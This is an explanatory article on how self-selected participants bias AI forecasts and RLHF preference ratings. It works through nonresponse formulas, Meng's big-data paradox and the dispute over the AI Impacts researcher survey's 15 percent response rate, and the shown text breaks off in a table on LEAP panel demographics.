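# How narrow participant pools bias AI forecasts and human feedback, and which corrections work

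## When does it matter who took part?

Public estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability come largely from AI researchers who answer surveys, competitors in forecasting tournaments, and users of forecasting websites. AI companies pay contractors and online workers to judge their models' answers, and train the models on those judgments. Neither the forecasters nor the raters are a cross-section of the public, and both groups are largely self-selected. Survey researchers have a well-developed theory of how such self-selection affects an average. The theory applies to both forecasts and ratings, but a distortion that makes one unusable can be harmless in the other.

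### Forecasts and ratings

A crowd forecast combines many people's predictions into one, usually by taking their mean or median. For example, an organiser might ask a few hundred people what score the best AI model will reach on some test by the end of next year, then publish the combined prediction. Once the actual score is known, anyone can compare the forecast with it.

Preference data record which of two or more AI answers a person, called a rater, judged better, or the scores the rater gave. Their best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a model that merely continues a text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it replies to questions reliably. Second, they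 show raters a prompt with two or more replies and ask which is better, often on a five-point or eight-point scale running from one reply to the other. They use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score an answer. Third, the first model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because the reward model scores replies that no rater has read, a taste that the raters happen to share can spread well beyond the examples they saw.

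RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and use AI models for some of the rating. Lambert says the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, and credits the human-preference stage mainly with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can reasonably differ on both.

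### What counts as a wrong answer

To illustrate why raters are used, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Unlike who is president of the United States, which poem is better is not a fact anyone can look up. But a result can be right or wrong about how many people in some group prefer the first poem. That group is the target population, the people whose views a result should represent. If the raters' taste in poems differs from the target population's, their verdict is wrong about that population by definition, and no later event will correct it.

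A forecast is different because it can be checked against what happens. An unrepresentative crowd does harm only if it makes the forecast less accurate, and it may well make it more accurate. Someone who wants to know next year's test score has little reason to want the public's average guess. An organiser may want superforecasters, people selected for very high accuracy in earlier tournaments, because they are unlike the general public.

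A line of arithmetic makes the difference precise. The error of a crowd forecast is the sum of two gaps:

$$\text{participants' mean} - \text{truth} = (\text{participants' mean} - \text{population's mean}) + (\text{population's mean} - \text{truth})$$

Survey theory deals with the gap between the participants' views and the population's. This is the only gap for preference data, because the population's view is what the data is meant to measure. A forecast has a second gap, between the population's view and the actual outcome. The second gap can be larger than the first, and the two partly cancel when they have opposite signs.

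Whether raters need to represent the public depends on what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters may play. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide because they represent the public. Raters played the first role for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. The pool can differ from the public without harm if that is the aim. The same is true when raters check whether an answer is true, because expertise matters more there and the task resembles forecasting.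 A representative pool becomes essential when the ratings stand for what a community wants, or when their legitimacy comes from the public.

Many projects don't state what role raters are meant to play. Coyne argues that when instructions only ask raters to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a rater cannot know whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. One dataset may therefore mix questions that have a true answer with questions whose answers depend on which population is asked. Some projects do name their population. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), for example, describes recruiting by demographic group and then adjusting to census figures.

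Forecasts are sometimes reported as claims about the people who made them. A headline that gives the year in which "AI researchers expect" some event describes what researchers believe, so a skewed set of respondents can make it false even if the event happens that year.

### How people go missing

People can be missing from a dataset for several reasons, and the usual response rate reflects only some of them. Some people were never on the organiser's list, and others were on it but never received an invitation. Others declined, or started and then dropped out, like a forecaster who makes one prediction in January and never updates it. In rating projects, the organiser may also have screened out some people for disagreeing.

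*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys that missed people at different stages of recruitment. One invited active Facebook users, so adults who did not use Facebook could not take part. The Census Bureau's survey started from a nearly complete list of addresses but could contact only the roughly 81 percent of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. The third used a panel that the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post from a similar address list, with tablets and internet access provided to members who had none. Reminders can bring in people who ignored the first invitation, but not people who were never on the list.

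None of this matters to an average unless absence goes together with the answer. Error that arises because the chance of being in the data is related to the answer is selection bias, and the part of it due to invited people who do not answer is nonresponse bias. The standard formula uses each person's response propensity, the probability that the person takes part if invited:

$$\text{bias of the participants' mean} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{response propensity},\ \text{answer})}{\text{mean response propensity}}$$

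The covariance is positive when people with higher answers are more likely to take part. In *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, Flygare and Hedlin credit the formula to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem and note that the covariance is hard to estimate because some people did not respond.

Take an invented population of 1,000 people, all of whom receive an invitation.

| Group | People | Chance of taking part | Expected participants | Answer |
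|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot users | 200 | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 10% | 80 | 40 |

Suppose first that the answers are preference data, and that 80 percent of the heavy users and 40 percent of the others prefer the longer of two replies. Then 48 percent of the whole population prefer it, compared with 62 percent of the participants. The formula gives the same gap. The mean propensity is 0.18 and the average of propensity times answer is 11.2, so the covariance is 11.2 − 0.18 × 48 = 2.56. Dividing that by 0.18 gives about 14 points. A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the model to write longer replies, even though a small majority of the population prefers shorter ones.

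Suppose the same numbers are forecasts. Every heavy user expects the best model to score 80 on some test, and everyone else expects 40. The mean is again 62 among participants and 48 in the population. If the model scores 70, the participants' mean is off by 8 points, while a representative group's would be off by 22. If it scores 45, the participants' mean is off by 17 and the representative group's by 3. Whether the skew makes the forecast worse depends on whether the over-represented people forecast more accurately than everyone else. Using the median doesn't remove the skew, because heavy users are a majority of the participants and raise the median from 40 in the population to 80 among participants.

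The overall response rate doesn't affect the bias in this calculation. If both groups' chances of taking part were a tenth as large, the covariance and the mean propensity would both shrink tenfold, so the bias would stay at 14 points. If the two chances were equal, the bias would disappear whether they were 50 percent or 1 percent, so a low response rate allows for bias but doesn't prove there is any.

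### Why a larger crowd may not help

The natural response to doubts about a sample is to collect more data. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how little this can achieve. Meng replaced the propensity with a plain record of what happened, equal to 1 for everyone in the data and 0 for everyone else. The error of the participants' mean is then exactly the covariance of that record with the answer, divided by f, the fraction of the population in the data. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a record of ones and zeros is √(f(1−f)). Dividing by f leaves

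$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

where ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. This is algebra and involves no assumption about how people came to take part, though it does presuppose that the recorded answers are honest. It also concerns means. When Meng wrote, a matching measure for other summaries was still an open problem, so for forecasts pooled by median the identity is a guide rather than an exact account.

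In a probability sample, one drawn at random from a list so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection, ρ differs from zero only by luck, and the luck shrinks as the population grows. Once people select themselves, nothing forces ρ down. Meng expressed the damage as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give an estimate of the same precision. It is roughly

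$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If the correlation between whether people respond and how they answer is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, an estimate based on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, is no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400. If the correlation is 0.005, an estimate based on 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

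A correlation of 0.005 between taking part and supporting a particular candidate matters when only 1 percent of people take part. In an evenly divided electorate, it means that 0.95 percent of one side and 1.05 percent of the other respond. The sample then splits 47.5 to 52.5, showing a 5-point gap between two tied candidates. Meng warned that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because extra respondents recruited in the same way reproduce the gap while shrinking the published margin of error around the wrong number.

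The vaccination surveys are the clearest real case because their estimates could be checked against official counts of first doses. Bradley and colleagues found that by May 2021 the Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's, with about 75,000 per round, overstated it by 14. The Ipsos panel, with about 1,000 respondents per round, was off by 4 points, and its stated margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. On this one question, a week of Facebook responses in April was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where the survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percent and one with 2,700 had an average error of 14 percent.

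*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias. This is a fair objection, because a ρ calculated from a known total error includes the effects of misreported answers and misunderstood questions, so the 17 points may not all be due to selection. Some of them surely are, since adults without a college degree were under-represented in the Facebook survey by nearly 20 points and were less likely to have been vaccinated. The reply also stresses that a dataset unfit for one purpose can be fit for another, such as following trends, and Meng likewise treats data quality as relative to the question. Here, though, the trend was also wrong, as the errors grew from a few points in January to their May levels.

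Rater pools are far smaller than these surveys, but the identity applies to them too. Suppose 1,000 raters represent 250 million adults on a question that divides those adults evenly. A correlation of only 0.0004 between being a rater and preferring the first answer puts the result off by 10 points, which makes it about as accurate as a survey of 25 randomly chosen adults. Asking each rater for a thousand more comparisons would reduce the random noise in the result but not the 10-point error.

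### Which absences known traits can repair

Whether anyone can correct the bias afterwards depends on why people are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, but their labels are confusing. In the first, people are missing purely by chance, yet "missing at random" is the name for the second. The three are easier to explain with the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users and non-users.

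If taking part is unrelated to the answer, as when the organiser draws names at random and everyone drawn replies, the covariance is zero apart from chance. There are fewer answers than if everyone had taken part, but there is no bias to correct.

In the example as it stands, absence is random once one accounts for a known trait, heavy use. Heavy users are five times as likely to take part as everyone else, but within each group, people who like long replies are as likely to take part as people who don't. The 80 participants from the larger group are therefore a fair sample of its 800 members. An analyst who knows the true size of each group can count each heavy user as 2 people and each of the others as 10. The estimate then falls from 62 percent to 48 percent, which is correct. This is the simplest form of weighting, which means counting some participants' answers more than others' so that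 the sample matches the target population on chosen traits.

The same weights can leave a large error when people's answers affect whether they take part. Of the 800 others, 320 like long replies and 480 do not. Suppose that 48 of the 320 take part but only 32 of the 480, perhaps because people who enjoy reading chatbot prose are more willing to spend an afternoon rating it. The pool still has 100 heavy users and 80 others, but 60 percent of those 80 now prefer the long reply, compared with 40 percent of all 800. The raw figure is 71 percent, and the weights lower it only to 64 percent, while the true figure is still 48 percent. Weighting can't remove the remaining error because it changes only the balance between groups, and this error arises within a group.

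An analyst cannot tell from the data which of these situations applies. Everyone in a sample took part, so, as Meng notes, it contains no direct information about how taking part relates to the answer. Recording more traits can help. If the organiser had recorded how much each person enjoys reading chatbot replies, much of the distortion might have become repairable. But the available traits may not be the right ones. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccination survey by age, sex, education, race and state, and its estimate was still 14 points off. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, a paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, says that the chance of responding often depends on the answer even after accounting for the known traits. The same could happen with AI, since researchers who think the subject is urgent may be more willing to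 answer a survey about it, and people who dislike chatbots seldom sign up to rate them.

Information from outside the sample does help. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) used data from 2016 to correct a poll on the 2024 American presidential election. The poll's organisers had picked 60,000 respondents from an online panel to resemble American adults on traits such as gender and race, but it still understated Donald Trump's support. After an adjustment for turnout, the correlation between answering the poll and voting for Trump averaged −0.0030, against −0.0045 in 2016. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 voters; the 4,222 Texans were equivalent to 19. Chooi then used the average correlation from the 2016 poll in Meng's identity to estimate the error in the 2024 figures, and subtracted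 it. This reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5, using only information available before election day. The method works only while the bias stays stable, and Chooi warns that it may not, especially if the poll changes how it recruits people.

Participation bias is unusually easy to measure in an election poll, because the outcome is the population's own choice. The outcome of an AI forecast reveals only the sum of two gaps, one between the participants and their colleagues and one between the whole field and what happened. That sum may be enough to correct the next forecast, but it does not show how much each gap contributed. Preference data have no later outcome to check against, so the size of their bias stays unknown unless someone finds the people who were missing and asks them.

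## How can one tell whether the people who did not answer think differently?

Survey researchers look for indirect evidence of what non-responders think. They use public records to compare the people who answered with those who didn't. They check whether the result depends on the most eager participants, and calculate how uneven participation would have to be to overturn it. They can also press some of the non-responders for an answer. A survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has gone through more of these checks than most, but critics still dispute what it shows.

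### How AI Impacts recruited researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 it described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. The latest full results are therefore from 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports them in detail.

They began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent.

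Much of the design aimed to stop opinions about AI from affecting who took part. The team wrote to each author individually, so enthusiasts could not pass the survey around. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To test payment, the team offered $50 to a random 5 percent of the list and nothing to another 5 percent, and the group offered money answered at a substantially higher rate. The team then offered everyone $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Payment can attract people with no particular interest in the subject, who are otherwise the most likely to be missing.

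Recipients who knew of AI Impacts and its interest in AI risk could still have guessed what the survey was about, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves, which had been widely publicised. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, tried invitations with different logos and saw no systematic difference in response. Grace describes this as an informal trial in which other parts of the invitation also changed.

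The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In October 2023, participants collectively gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 wave. That forecast is now of historical interest. The survey also asked participants to suppose HLMI exists and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median participant gave the worst outcome 5 percent, and 57.8 percent of participants gave it at least 5 percent. Critics suspect that these figures for the worst outcome reflect who chose to answer.

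### What public records show about the non-responders

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders and looked up each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and sector (industry or academia). Some groups were clearly under-represented among the responders.

| Group | Presence among responders | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-responders | Same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as academics (5%) |
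| Women | 66% as common as among non-responders | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | Answered at 69% of the overall rate | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all participants |
| People in Asia | Answered at 84% of the overall rate | Participants with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier |

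Industry researchers were the most under-represented, but their median for an extremely bad outcome matched that of academics, so adding more of them would probably not change the median. Adding more highly cited authors would change the 57.8 percent by a fraction of a point. Women answered differently, but only about one in ten of the researchers were women. At that rate, the two samples would contain roughly 24 and 59 women, few enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

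The paper concludes that seniority had little effect on opinions about extremely bad outcomes. That is true when seniority is measured by citations, but among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48.0 percent gave such an outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 57.8 percent of the whole sample. The comparison with non-responders included when people started their PhDs but not how long they had worked in their current field. If people with long experience in their field were less likely to answer, the 57.8 percent is somewhat too high.

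The gap in Asian responses is the easiest to correct. Of the 1,609 participants who forecast HLMI and gave the region of their first degree, 624 (38.8 percent) had studied in Asia. If Asian-educated researchers answered at 84 percent of the overall rate, they made up 38.8 ÷ 0.84, or about 46 percent, of everyone invited, so the sample underrepresents them by 7.4 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 11-year difference in forecasts gives 0.8 years, so a sample with the right share would have put HLMI about ten months earlier.

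This correction mixes two variables. In the paper, the 84 percent is for people *in* Asia, while the 11 years is for people who took their first degree there. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California belongs only to the second group. If such people answered at the normal rate, the true correction is smaller than ten months. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics that Grace published in October 2025, treats both figures as being about place of study. It also points out that this bias is the opposite of the one the critics suspect. Asian-educated participants gave a median of 10 percent to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, compared with 5 percent among those educated in Europe or North America, so including more Asian-educated people would make the participants as a whole look more worried.

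The ten-month correction for Asian participation is also small compared with the effect of wording. The survey asked a random half of participants in how many years HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. Because the groups were random, the 17-year gap comes from the wording, and it is about twenty times the correction.

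*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap also appears in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. The median participant asked for a year put a 50 percent chance 20 years away, while the median participant asked for a probability gave 50 percent at 40 years. A third version of the question, which asked when all *occupations* could be automated instead of all tasks, moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116. Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers and used medians where the original analysis used means, which gave 2073. The choice of question and method affected these forecasts far more than any gap in participation that the public records could reveal.

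### Enthusiasts and refusers

Public records don't show how interested someone is in the future of AI, and that interest is the trait most likely to affect both whether people answer and what they say. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, with an estimated response rate of 10 percent, and warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less so. Field separated participants from academia, industry and AI safety so that readers could see each group's answers. AI Impacts asked its participants how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey described as having a particular interest.

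This 10.3 percent is too small a group to produce the result. Suppose that all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and that none of them belonged in the sample. Then 53 percent of the remaining participants (47.5 / 89.7) would still have given it at least a 5 percent chance. AI Impacts also looked at only the participants who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median for human extinction or a similar loss of power was 5 percent, the same as for everyone.

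More interested people did give higher figures on the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9 percent among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. Their two breakdowns of the broader question about outcomes contradict each other. In one, both groups have a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome. In the other, 71 percent of the group that had thought more about the issue gave it more than 10 percent, which would put that group's median above 10. The second breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the whole sample, where only 38 percent gave it 10 percent or more. The difference between 9 and 5 percent is safer to rely on. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, it could arise because thinking about the risk makes people more worried or because worried people spend more time thinking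 about it.

People can also leave once they see the questions. Few did so in this survey, as 95 percent of participants reached the end and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Even the question that people skipped most, about automating AI researchers' own jobs, had answers from 90 percent. A larger group, another 492 people, opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages, and the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 left because they found the topic absurd, and would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, adding them would reduce the share who gave it at least 5 percent from 57.8 percent to 49 percent. If all of them would have given it at least 5 percent, the share would rise to 64 percent.

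People who dismiss the subject and never open the survey are harder to study, but an earlier survey shows that they exist. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, who declined the questionnaire because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote.

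AI Impacts tried to find out how common such refusals are. In 2024 it gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of recipients used it. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. AI Impacts concludes that people who refused because of their opinions could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though it considers even that unlikely, and it expects the effect on the results to be small.

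The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose that 10 percent of the 15,681 non-responders refused because of their opinions and would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, while the other 90 percent resemble the participants. The share of all researchers who would give it at least a 5 percent chance is then 53 percent, compared with 57.8 percent of participants. If 2 in 12 non-responders refused because of their opinions, as in the poll, the share would be just under 50 percent. Twelve replies are too few to choose between these figures, and the people who explained themselves were also self-selected.

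### The worst case

All of these estimates assume something about the non-responders. It is possible to assume nothing and ask what the most extreme possibilities are. If a fraction *r* of the people invited took part, and a share *s* of participants gave a certain answer, then the share of everyone invited who would give it lies between

$$r s \quad \text{and} \quad r s + (1 - r)$$

The lower limit is the share if no non-responder would give the answer, and the upper limit is the share if all of them would. For the AI Impacts survey, *r* is 0.15 and *s* is 0.578, so the share of researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent lies between 9 percent and 94 percent. The median is even less certain, because when fewer than half of the people invited take part, the non-responders could move it to any value from 0 to 100 percent.

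These worst-case bounds are correct but nearly useless, because no one believes that all 15,681 researchers who did not respond hold the same view. The bounds do show how much any conclusion from a 15 percent response rate depends on assumptions about the other 85 percent.

The bounds also show why response-rate thresholds offer less protection than they seem to. The width of the interval is 1 − *r*, so a survey with the same result and a response rate of 60 percent would have bounds of 35 and 75 percent, which would still not prove that most researchers hold the view. Bounds become useful when few people are missing, as with the 5 percent who started the AI Impacts survey and did not finish. AI Impacts supposes that these were the least worried 5 percent, and that the least worried 5 percent of those who remained skipped the second question about extinction. The medians would still be 5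 percent.

### The dispute over the 15 percent

As soon as the 2023 results came out, commenters on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary on an online forum, argued about the response rate. A commenter called lilly, who had run surveys, argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Expert surveys usually have low response rates, but lilly did not think this excused the low rate here, because the subject was unusually loaded and few other surveys pay participants so well. Several medical journals refuse to publish surveys with response rates below 60 percent. lilly also reported that a computer science professor who was sympathetic to worries about AI said the results did not match conversations with colleagues. lilly estimated that participants were paid about $138,000 in total, and thought it would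 have been better to invite 4,000 researchers at random and offer each of them $100.

Grace replied that the invitation had not revealed the topic in any detail, and that offering $100 the year before had "if anything" lowered the response rate. lilly doubted that a larger reward could lower the rate and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace also asked why personal impressions of what researchers think should be less biased than a survey. This is a good question, because a professor's friends are a much smaller and more selected group than 2,778 authors.

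AI Impacts later compared the 15 percent response rate with those of other surveys. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26 percent, but implies about 10 percent for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited in a similar way, had a response rate of 4 percent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 study, emailed authors from leading machine learning conferences and told them only that its topic was connected with AI; 6.2 percent took part. So 15 percent is a respectable rate for this population and doesn't suggest that the organisers were careless, but the results could still be biased.

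Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked lilly to put a number on the suspected bias. His approach needs only one unknown, which can be called the selection ratio, *k*: how many times as likely people with a certain view are to answer as people without it. If a share *s* of participants hold the view, the true share is

$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1 - s)}$$

The table below shows the results of applying the formula to the 57.8 percent of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. The last two columns show the response rates that each ratio implies.

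| Selection ratio | True share | Response rate of people with this view | Response rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 3 | 31% | 28% | 9% |

Christiano thought a ratio of 3 was implausibly large and would have been surprised even by 2. The largest differences between demographic groups in the survey were around 1.5, and he saw no reason why opinions about risk should matter more than that when the invitation only mentioned progress in AI. He was discussing a different figure, the roughly 40 percent of participants who gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He estimated that with a ratio of 1.5 in either direction, the true figure might be 30 or 50 percent.

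His limit of 1.5 is reasonable for a vague invitation, but researchers' willingness to answer can vary much more when a survey concerns them directly. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) surveyed participants in the ICLR 2025 conference about its reviewing practices. About 6 percent of authors responded, as did 11 percent of reviewers, 39 percent of area chairs, who oversee reviewers, and 89 percent of the 71 senior area chairs. These differences come from people's roles, not their opinions, but according to the paper, people with stronger opinions about open reviewing were probably also more likely to respond. AI Impacts hid its survey's topic to avoid this kind of selection.

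The table supports part of each side's case. If the more worried researchers were only 1.37 times as likely to answer as the less worried, the share of all researchers who see at least a 5 percent risk of an extremely bad outcome would fall to half. At any higher ratio, most researchers would put the risk below 5 percent, and so would the median researcher. Christiano found a ratio of 1.5 plausible, and it requires only that 18 percent of the more worried researchers answer and 12 percent of the less worried. The claim that a *majority* of AI researchers see at least a 5 percent risk is therefore fragile. By Meng's identity, a ratio of 1.5 would make the 2,778 answers about as accurate on this question as a random sample of 25 researchers.

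A weaker claim, that more than a few AI researchers worry about catastrophe, is much safer. Even if worried researchers were 3 times as likely to answer as everyone else, almost a third of all researchers would see at least a 5 percent risk. For that share to fall to one in ten, the worried would have to be 12 times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe when the invitation never mentioned risk. lilly is right that a 15 percent response rate can't rule out a serious bias, but the bias would have to be enormous to make this weaker claim false. AI Impacts says it ran the survey partly to disprove the view that hardly any AI researchers worry about catastrophe.

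The same test applies to newer surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If the figure were 55 percent, for example, supporters would need to be only 1.22 times as likely as opponents to answer for the true share to be half.

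### Asking the reluctant

A selection ratio shows how much bias would matter, and estimating it requires evidence about people who are hard to persuade to respond. The easiest source is the participants who answered late. In 2022 the first invitations brought response rates of 8 to 9 percent, and several reminders raised the rate to about 17 percent, so about half of the participants would not have responded without reminders. An analyst can compare these late participants with the early ones. If 62 percent of early participants and 54 percent of late ones saw at least a 5 percent risk, the share among people who never answered might well be lower still. Equal figures would be mildly reassuring.

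Comparing early and late participants assumes that people who never answer are more like the late ones. This is plausible if most of them are busy, but not if they object to the survey, as another reminder would not have changed the mind of an objector like Dreyfus. Grace and colleagues did not include this comparison in their published checks, although survey software normally records when each answer arrives.

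The payment trial offers a cleaner comparison, but it was too small to detect any but large differences. Chance decided who was offered $50, so the two invited groups had the same opinions on average. Any difference between the answers of paid and unpaid participants would therefore show how people who answered because of the money differ from those who would have answered without it. But each group had only about 1,000 people, which would yield about 150 participants even at the final response rate. With so few, only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more would stand out from chance. The unpaid group was also offered payment later, so only its answers from the first few days can be used.

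The most direct method is to pick some non-responders at random and pursue them. Müller and Bostrom did this after their survey in 2012 and 2013. They selected 28 non-responders, 11 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from a list of 100 leading AI authors, and sent each a personal email urging them to help understand the bias. Three answered. Two were leading authors, who expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, and one was a conference participant, who gave a date between that group's median and mean. This is weak evidence that the non-responders were not all sceptical about HLMI, but three answers from 28 people can't establish it, and those three had also chosen to reply.

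A larger and more persistent attempt could narrow the range considerably. Suppose AI Impacts picked 300 of its non-responders at random and persuaded 60 percent of them to answer, and 45 percent of those saw at least a 5 percent risk. Depending on how the 120 who still refused would have answered, the share among non-responders would lie between 27 and 67 percent. Including the original participants would give a range of 32 to 66 percent for all researchers, apart from sampling error, instead of 9 to 94. The 300 extra invitations would narrow the range far more than another 10,000 sent in the usual way. AI Impacts says it could still try something similar, by paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. The disappointing trial of $100 suggests that phone calls or requests from colleagues might be needed as well as money.

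Researchers sometimes ask existing participants whether they would join another survey, and treat those who say no as stand-ins for non-responders. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) did this for a proposed survey panel combining people and AI. Those who said they were likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they were unlikely to, averaging 3.63 against 3.13 on an attitude scale. They were also more often men and leaned further to the political right. All the participants had already agreed to take one survey, so the method misses people who refuse every survey. Still, the result suggests that selection can favour people who are enthusiastic about AI as well as people who worry about it.

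Lastly, a survey can include a benchmark question, one whose answer for the whole population is already known. Bradley and colleagues used official vaccination counts in this way to check American surveys. If participants differ from the population on the benchmark, they may differ on related questions too. There is no official count of AI researchers' opinions, and other surveys are a poor substitute because some people don't answer those either. In 2019 a different team put AI Impacts' question about long-run outcomes to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 of them took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent in that survey, compared with 5 percent in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference might come from who answered, the questions that came before, or a real change of opinion.

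Public signatures would make a better benchmark. In 2023 many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models, another warning of extinction, or both. The signatories' names are public, and AI Impacts knows whom it invited and who answered, so it could compare the share of signatories among the 2,778 participants with the share among the 15,681 non-responders. Signing is much more closely tied to concern about AI risk than gender or citations are, so the two shares would give a direct but rough estimate of the selection ratio.

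## Why do whole panels of forecasters misjudge AI in the same direction?

Even if everyone invited to a survey answers, the forecast can be wrong because they may all share the same mistake. Experts and superforecasters have both given low chances to results that AI models went on to achieve, sometimes within weeks. The best-documented panel consists mostly of men, North Americans and people with postgraduate degrees, which may contribute to the shared error. Its members also read the same news and start from the same figures, which could lead even a more diverse panel to make the same mistake.

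### Who forecasts AI

Thousands of volunteers on the website Metaculus give probabilities for well-defined events, and the site publishes a median that gives recent predictions more weight. Manifold is a prediction market, where users trade on outcomes and the price serves as the crowd forecast. Small teams of selected forecasters also publish predictions. One of them, Samotsvety, chose its members for their results on Metaculus and similar sites, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In January 2023 its combined forecast implied about a 28 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with a comparably large effect, would arrive by 2030. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.

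The Forecasting Research Institute has compared experts with superforecasters in two projects, a 2022 tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has asked for forecasts about once a month since June 2025. LEAP finds its superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. These communities recruit from one another, so two forecasts may agree partly because some of the same people contributed to both.

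LEAP also has the fullest figures on who takes part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the experts the team first set out to recruit with those who answered the first survey.

| Trait | Experts targeted | Experts who answered | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
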